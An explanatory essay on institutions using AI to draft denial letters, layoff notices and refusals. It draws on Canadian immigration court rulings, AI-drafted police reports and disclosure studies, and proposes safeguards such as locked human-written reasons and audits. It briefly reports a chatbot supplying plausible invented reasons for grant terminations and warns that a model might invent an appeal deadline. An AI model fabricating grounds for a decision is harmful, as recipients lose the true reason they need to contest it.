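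In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man argued that AI had been involved in refusing his work permit. The court rejected the argument because the evidence showed an officer had made the decision. It also held that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable. Karas and Asadi conclude that a general objection to the software will fail, and that an applicant has to connect the software to a specific error.

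Applicants have done better by attacking the reasons themselves. In *Safarian v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)*, a 2023 Federal Court case, an Iranian industrial engineer had applied to study for an MBA. The officer doubted his plan because his earlier studies were in another field, he had held the same job for seven years, and his employer had promised a promotion without mentioning a pay rise. Justice Sébastien Grammond wrote that boilerplate is "not in itself objectionable", but that the court must be satisfied the officer considered the facts. He called the officer's reasons "devoid of logic", since people often take an MBA after studying something else.

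The government's lawyer then offered a better reason for the refusal, arguing that the promotion might not change Safarian's job because the duties in the employer's letter closely matched those in his CV. Grammond refused to consider this argument because the officer's notes did not mention it. An institution subject to this rule can't send a weak letter and then have a lawyer or a model improve its reasons after someone objects.

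Five days later, Grammond decided *Khosravi v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023) in the Federal Court. Kimia Khosravi had left engineering to work in tourism and wanted to build a resort hotel on her family's land in northern Iran. She applied for a one-year diploma in hotel and tourism management. The officer objected, in three stock sentences, that the course was below the level of her previous studies, redundant and too expensive.

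Those sentences did not address her change of career. Grammond thought the officer needed to explain, "perhaps in one sentence", why a course in hotel management was redundant for a former engineer who worked as a tour guide. The officer's notes read as if someone had picked out a few facts and ticked the matching boxes. Grammond did not decide whether Chinook had caused the mistake, but he held that using such a tool does not excuse an officer from considering the whole application.

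Both applicants won, but the court only sent their cases back to different officers for new decisions. Courts have continued to apply the same test. In a later case, the government suggested that an officer's boilerplate merely could have been more "robust". The Federal Court rejected this because the boilerplate did not address at all why the applicant, a man named Shaikh, wanted to study in Canada.

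### What happens to the working material

The Federal Court's *Mehrara v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024) also dealt with the records that the software leaves behind. Fatemah Mehrara had trained in chemical engineering and run a production workshop until the pandemic halted it, and she applied for a management course to help her start again. The officer saw no "logical progression" in her plan. Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why Mehrara's detailed evidence was unconvincing.

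Mehrara also argued that the court could not review the decision properly because the department does not keep some of the information Chinook produces while an officer works on an application. Battista disagreed because her evidence and the officer's reasons were enough to show the error. He also refused to abandon the usual presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence. According to the blog Administrative Law Matters, the result is that people are entitled to know "not much at all" about the technology's role.

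According to Karas and Asadi, Battista still cautioned in the judgment that systematically deleting material generated by the software may not be best practice, especially where it includes risk indicators. Risk indicators are warning flags that may affect how an officer sees an applicant. Battista also quoted another judge's concern that withholding the information behind a decision can make the decision immune from review.

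Karas (2026) notes in *AI and accountability* that applicants must show how technology affected their cases but often can't obtain the information to do it. The humanities grantees were able to get such information because DOGE had kept ChatGPT's answers.

AI drafting makes these records more important because it could weaken the test that helped Safarian, Khosravi and Mehrara. In *Mehrara*, Battista reasoned that a court can tell whether an officer considered important evidence by looking for an analysis of it in the reasons. This works well against boilerplate, which visibly leaves the evidence out. But a language model with access to Khosravi's study plan could easily have added the missing sentence: "Although the applicant intends to open a hotel, her existing business degree already provides the relevant skills."

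That sentence addresses her evidence, and a court might accept it even if the officer had never read the plan. The sentence would be harder to challenge than the invented job duties in the other Canadian refusal. To find out whether the officer had reached that conclusion, the court would need the instruction, the draft and any record of what the officer opened. The courts in the Chinook cases did not have to resolve this problem, because Chinook's stock sentences were not written for a particular applicant.

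### Rules that stop short of drafting

Most of these laws regulate the decision or the reasons, and let the institution choose who or what writes the letter. For example, California's AB 1979, a 2026 bill, prevents hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The April version described in the California Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026) expressly allowed AI to write communications that do not involve professional judgement.

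That distinction makes sense for an appointment reminder, but a denial letter is harder to classify. A clinician may use her own judgement to refuse a treatment and then have a model write the explanation. If the explanation includes a reason she did not have, the model has done part of the work that the law reserves for her.

A few rules address authorship. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of AI-generated text only when it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it makes an exception where a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. The rule doesn't cover a private denial letter. Another California bill, *SB 1248*, describes a ban on state agency staff presenting work generated solely by an automated system as their own. A clerk who changed a few words might avoid the ban, since the work would no longer be solely the system's.

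There is a reasonable case for not requiring letters to disclose that AI wrote them. Ms Hale needs a true reason and a working address for her appeal more than she needs to know who wrote the letter, and a "written with AI" label above an empty explanation would help her little. But a duty to give reasons still requires the letter to state the actual grounds for the decision. If her insurer refuses her claim on one ground and a model writes a letter giving another, the insurer may have broken that duty.

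## What would keep AI-drafted bad news accountable?

The most useful safeguard is probably to have whoever decides a case write down the reason, and to stop the drafting model from changing it. Institutions can also name a decision-maker whom recipients can reach, keep the model's instructions and drafts, disclose that they used AI, and check samples of letters against the case files. No published study appears to have tested any of these safeguards on AI-drafted denials, layoff notices or rejections. Support for them comes from failures such as the one involving the humanities grants, a dispute over AI-written police reports, and disclosure experiments in other settings.

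| Safeguard | Letters sound alike | Nobody answers for the letter | Recipients miss or don't contest a wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision-maker people can reach | No effect | Helps | Helps those who call |
| A reason the model can't change | Affects reasons, not tone | Helps | Helps |
| Stored instructions and drafts | No effect | Helps afterwards | Helps only once someone complains |
| Disclosure of AI | No effect | Helps slightly | Unclear |
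| Checks against case files | Helps if someone compares institutions | Helps slightly | Helps |

### A decision-maker people can reach

Ms Hale's letter should name someone who can explain why the insurer refused her claim and can change or at least reopen the decision. Michael McDonald, whose name was on the humanities grant notices, could do neither. If software made the decision, the letter should say so and name the person who can override it.

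This takes staff time. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials a year, one recipient in twenty calls, and each call takes half an hour, including rereading the file. The calls would take 2,500 hours a year, the work of one to two full-time employees. Writing the same denials by hand, at 15 minutes a letter, would take 25,000 hours, so the calls would use up roughly a tenth of the time AI drafting saves.

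Naming the wrong person can do harm. If the insurer prints the name of the agent who pressed "send", angry policyholders will call somebody who may never have seen the file. She becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for something she had little control over. Some callers will also be abusive. An employer that lays off 300 people may reasonably want to withhold a junior manager's surname, but a first name and a direct line would still let people reach him.

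The safeguard also fails if nobody answers the phone. An auditor could call 50 of the numbers and count how often she reaches someone with the authority to reopen a case. A manager who has to take these calls has good reason to read the letters before they go out.

### Writing the reason first

In the invented water-damage case, Paul Reyes would read the file, make his decision and type the reason into a form: "The plumber's report concludes that this leak began several months ago, and your policy doesn't cover slow leaks (section 4, clause 2)." The software would save this with his name and the time, then add a fixed paragraph with the deadline and address for requesting a review. After that, the model would write the greeting, the expression of regret and the sentences that join the parts. The software would insert Reyes's reason word for word and reject any draft that changed it.

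The order matters because a model will supply a plausible reason if nobody gives it one, as ChatGPT did for the humanities grants. If Reyes writes the reason first, an investigator can at least see what he wrote before the model produced any text. Locking the reason would also keep one advantage of form letters, since people given the same reason could still see that the wording matched.

If typing a reason takes two minutes, writing reasons for 100,000 denials a year would take about 3,300 extra hours. Some of those reasons will be full of jargon, a problem Allstate's executives say AI solved. The insurer could let the model propose a plainer version, as long as Reyes has to approve it and the system keeps both versions.

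Locking the sentence that gives the reason does not ensure that the reason is a good one. Agents in a hurry may paste in stock sentences, as Canadian immigration officers did, or ask a chatbot for a reason and paste that. Reyes could also lie. The model's courteous sentences can also contradict the locked one, for instance by telling someone dismissed for poor work that performance was not the issue. The institution would have to forbid the model to add any statement about the case, then check its drafts for such statements.

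### Police reports and their first drafts

American police forces have already argued about whether to keep AI drafts. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, sells Draft One, a tool that uses a version of ChatGPT to turn body-camera audio into a draft report. The officer is supposed to edit the draft before exporting it. Supporters emphasise that such tools could save time, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for California lawmakers.

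In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One and concluded that neither a police chief nor an independent researcher had any meaningful way to audit how officers used it. If an officer generated several drafts from one recording, nobody could tell whether the model had interpreted the audio differently each time. Axon promotes its audit log as its main transparency measure, but EFF obtained examples of the log and found that they revealed little.

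In a statement in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replied that this was normal, pointing out that police have long kept only the final, approved report and that officers remain fully responsible for its content. But Draft One lets an officer blame the AI for a disputed sentence, which he couldn't do if he had written every draft himself, and EFF argues that it would be difficult to find out whether he was lying. A claims agent could make the same excuse about a false statement in an AI-drafted denial.

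Rather than wait for better records, the prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, told police that it would not accept any report narrative produced with AI assistance, according to EFF. An ombudsman or appeals panel could adopt a milder version of this policy and ignore any reason in a denial letter unless the institution can show that a person wrote or approved it.

California chose to allow AI-written reports and regulate them. Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. When an officer uses AI to write any part of a report, the law requires:

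- a notice on every page that names the AI program and states that AI wrote the report "either fully or in part", as LCW's *SB 524* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains
- the officer's signature, verifying that he reviewed the report and that its facts are true, in the words of a California Legislature analysis
- the first AI draft, kept for as long as the official report
- an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage behind the report, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws

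The law does not treat the first draft as the officer's own statement. EFF explains that the law is meant to let judges, defence lawyers and auditors see which parts the officer wrote and which came from the computer. Kate Chatfield, head of the California Public Defenders Association, gave another reason in a California State Senate press release, saying that police narratives too often become "the default truth". An insurer's account of a leak can be treated the same way, since it is often the only written account an appeals desk has.

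Denial letters would need a broader rule. The California Legislature defines a first draft as the initial text "produced solely by AI", which suits a tool that works from a recording. A letter depends much more on what somebody told the model to write. If a manager's standing instruction is to avoid anything that invites a dispute, the first draft may already lack the appeal deadline, and comparing it with the final letter would not reveal the omission. An agent might also generate five drafts and send the vaguest. The record should include the standing instructions, the agent's request, every draft, the final text, and who approved it and when.

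Storing these records would cost very little. If each of Allstate's 50,000 daily messages came with 20 kilobytes of them, the total would be about one gigabyte a day, and a year's worth would fit on an ordinary hard drive. The institution's lawyers will worry more about the contents. A thief could steal the medical and financial details, and a policyholder's lawyer could use the records in court. An institution might therefore delete the records if it were allowed to.

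The records also help only if somebody reads them. Defence lawyers routinely examine police reports because a client's freedom may depend on it, but most people with a denied claim have no lawyer. Recipients would benefit more if they could request the record behind their own letter without paying or suing, and if a regulator could demand records in bulk. The institution should keep each record at least until the recipient's deadline to appeal or sue has passed.

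### Telling recipients that AI wrote the letter

People trust others less when they admit to using AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found this effect however they framed the disclosure, whether it was voluntary or mandatory, and even when people already knew about the AI use. In *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*, their article for PsyPost, the two researchers describe 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives some of the results:

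| Who disclosed using AI | Who judged them | Fall in trust |
|---|---|---|
| A professor, for grading | Students | 16% |
| A firm, in its advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| A graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

People who knew AI well and often used it reacted the same way. But the effect may depend on how a disclosure is worded. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of how much detail news readers get about AI use, found that not every disclosure reduced trust, and that readers wanted more transparency even though it could make them trust the news less.

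None of these examples is a denial or a layoff notice. A policyholder may trust her insurer so little after a refusal that a label makes no difference. If the label does lower her trust, that harms the insurer but may not harm her. She might check the letter more carefully and find a mistake, or she might see no point in appealing to a machine. The label can't help her tell a correct denial from an incorrect one, because it would appear on both.

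An insurer that voluntarily discloses its AI use may look worse than a competitor that keeps quiet, so each has a reason to say nothing. A legal duty to disclose would remove that disadvantage, though disclosure would still reduce trust. Schilke and Reimann write in an article for the University of Arizona that their findings suggest people lose even more trust when someone else exposes the AI use. Silence is therefore risky for an insurer with thousands of employees, which can hardly count on keeping its drafting software secret.

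California's wording for police reports shows that a label can be accurate and nearly useless. A reader who learns that AI wrote a report "either fully or in part" doesn't know whether it corrected the punctuation or described the arrest. A more informative note to Ms Hale would be: "Paul Reyes refused this claim and wrote the reason above. Software drafted the rest of the letter." She would then know which sentence to challenge and whom to ask. The note is useful only if Reyes did write the reason, so it depends on the lock.

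### Checking letters against the files

An institution can find missing and false information in its letters by having two people answer the same questions from different documents:

1. Draw letters at random from all the bad-news messages sent that month, including those nobody contested, and take a separate sample for each set of drafting instructions.
2. Have one reviewer read each case file without the letter, and write down who decided, what they decided, on what ground, and how the recipient can challenge it.
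3. Have another reviewer answer the same four questions from the letter alone.
4. Compare the answers, and mark each item in the letter as correct, missing or wrong.
5. Record how many recipients of each version appealed and how many of them won.

A reviewer who reads a fluent letter before the file may find support for the letter's reason because she is looking for it. Keeping the documents apart avoids this. Wrong items need their own category because they can do more damage than missing ones.

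Reviewers can find common faults by checking a modest random sample of letters. If one letter in a hundred lacks the appeal deadline, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such letter, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. If one letter in twenty has the fault, 60 letters give about the same chance. At half an hour for each letter and its file, checking 300 would take 150 hours. Ordinary software can search every letter for a date and an address, so reviewers can concentrate on the reasons given.

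This check fails if the file contains the same false reason as the letter, or leaves out the real one, as the government's first 27 documents did in the humanities grants case. So someone outside the department should choose the sample, see the original records and question some of the people who made the decisions.

A regulator, unlike a single insurer, could also score letters from ten insurers in the same way and see whether insurers that share a model all leave out the same thing. That would be the first direct evidence on whether AI drafting spreads errors between institutions.

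### Testing whether wording changes appeals

To test whether softer wording discourages people from appealing, an insurer could randomly assign each denial to one of two versions of the letter and count the appeals for each. Checking the letters' content would not show this. Comparing this year's appeals with last year's would not isolate the effect of the wording, because new policies, new kinds of claim or a story in the news could also change the number of appeals.

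The number of letters needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of recipients who appeal under the two versions. The figure 1.96 limits to 5 per cent the chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The figure 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the stated size if it exists. For a fall from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, the squared term is about 7.85, the term in square brackets is about 0.0178 and the denominator is 0.000004, so n is about 35,000.

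| Share who appeal now | After a fall of one-fifth | Letters needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3%, as in HealthCare.gov plans | 0.24% | About 117,000 |
| 1%, as in the invented insurer | 0.8% | About 35,000 |
| 11.5%, as in Medicare Advantage | 9.2% | About 2,750 |

An insurer with 100,000 denials a year could send 35,000 of each version in a little over eight months. One with 5,000 a year would need 14 years, but a regulator could combine results from many small insurers. An individual recipient can't learn about the effect of wording from one letter. Even a consumer group that collected 1,000 letters of each version would expect about ten appeals from one set and eight from the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

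The insurer also needs to know whether the appeals people didn't file would have succeeded. If half of all appeals win, successful appeals would fall from 0.5 per cent of denials to 0.4 per cent, and detecting that drop would take about 70,000 letters per version. It would take less work to review a few hundred uncontested denials from each group and estimate how many mistakes the appeals had missed.

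An insurer that wants fewer appeals can use the same experiment to find the letter that most discourages them. Companies routinely test which version of an email sells more, and a manager with a target for reducing disputes could in good conscience test denial letters the same way and keep the version that led to fewer appeals. A regulator could guard against this by requiring insurers to report such tests and to judge the versions by how many wrong denials they correct. Both versions should identify the decision-maker and state the decision, the reason and how to request a review, so that only the tone varies and nobody loses information by taking part.

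### What the drafting model should do

Suppose a claims agent asks a model for a warm letter refusing Ms Hale's claim, but gives no reason for the refusal or tells the model to leave the reason out. The model could write the letter, ask for the reason, or object. AI developers publish rules for their models that are relevant to this choice.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It distinguishes operators, businesses that build products on Claude, from users, who type requests to it. Here the insurer is the operator, the agent is the user, and Ms Hale, whom the letter affects most, is neither.

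Anthropic doesn't want Claude to tell white lies, give deliberately vague answers to placate people, or create false impressions through selective emphasis. But these honesty rules cover only what Claude asserts on its own behalf. When Claude helps someone else write something, Anthropic instead wants it to consider how likely and severe any harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether Claude would cause it directly or only help someone who does.

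Claude should usually give operators the benefit of the doubt when an instruction could have a legitimate business reason. Anthropic's example is an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't take its answer as a prediction about delays. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to produce deceptive or harmful documents. Under these rules, Claude should probably refuse to write that Ms Hale's leak was gradual if it knows the insurer refused her claim for another reason. It is much less clear whether Claude should refuse an instruction to keep the letter short and leave out the reason.

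Anthropic's rules would protect Ms Hale more if she learned of the refusal by chatting with Claude on the insurer's website instead of by letter, even if the insurer, the decision and the model were the same. In the chat she would be a user, and Anthropic does not allow operators to have Claude deceive users or withhold information in ways that damage their interests.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by authority in its October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025). A model should obey the company that builds on it unless OpenAI's higher-ranked rules forbid it, and those rules mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm, breaking the law and undermining the ranking. OpenAI gives these companies broad latitude partly because it trusts that companies that restrict their users too much will lose business. Such competition doesn't protect Ms Hale very well, since the drafting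 tool's users are claims agents and she can't take a denied claim to a different insurer.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI wants such changes to be explicit so that people can see them. This could matter for letters, since people in the die-roll experiments cheated most when they could avoid spelling it out. If a model won't mislead unless explicitly told to, a manager who wants a misleading letter has to write that instruction, and an investigator can read it if the insurer keeps its instructions. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended.

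There is a serious case for deferring to the institution. A model works from one request, which rarely shows what else the recipient will get. An insurer may print the appeal instructions on a separate page, or a lawyer may have removed the reason for a decision because a police investigation is under way. OpenAI also argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. In its example, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. Insurers answer to regulators and courts for their letters, and many people would prefer that to having a software company decide what a fair denial must contain.

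The case for having a model flag problems in a letter is that AI drafting removes people who might have objected, as some managers did in the experiments by Lavelle and colleagues. A model that prompts the user for a missing reason restores a little of that check without overruling anybody. Anthropic expects Claude to mention other bugs it notices while fixing a programmer's code, and a missing appeal deadline is a comparable fault in a letter. A developer that built in this behavior could improve letters from many institutions at once.

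Asking is usually the best response, because it takes the agent a few seconds and leaves the decision with the insurer. Complying makes sense when the instruction concerns only tone, and openly refusing makes sense when following the instruction would make the letter false.

| What the agent asks for | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| A kinder version of a complete refusal | Write it and keep every fact |
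| A refusal letter, with no reason supplied | Leave a marked gap and ask for the reason |
| A letter that doesn't mention appeals | Ask whether the customer will get that information separately, and write the letter if so |
| A reason that the case file contradicts | Refuse, and tell the agent why |

The model should not quietly add an appeal paragraph that the agent told it to leave out. It might invent the appeal deadline, and the agent might not notice the change. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to be open about any part of a task it declines, instead of secretly doing a worse job.

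If the model sent agents a question about every denial, they would soon learn to dismiss the questions without reading them, so it should send one only when the letter lacks something the recipient needs. A fully automated system may have no agent to answer, so the insurer would have to hold incomplete letters until an employee supplied the missing facts. A manager in a hurry could switch that step off or move to a model that never sends questions.
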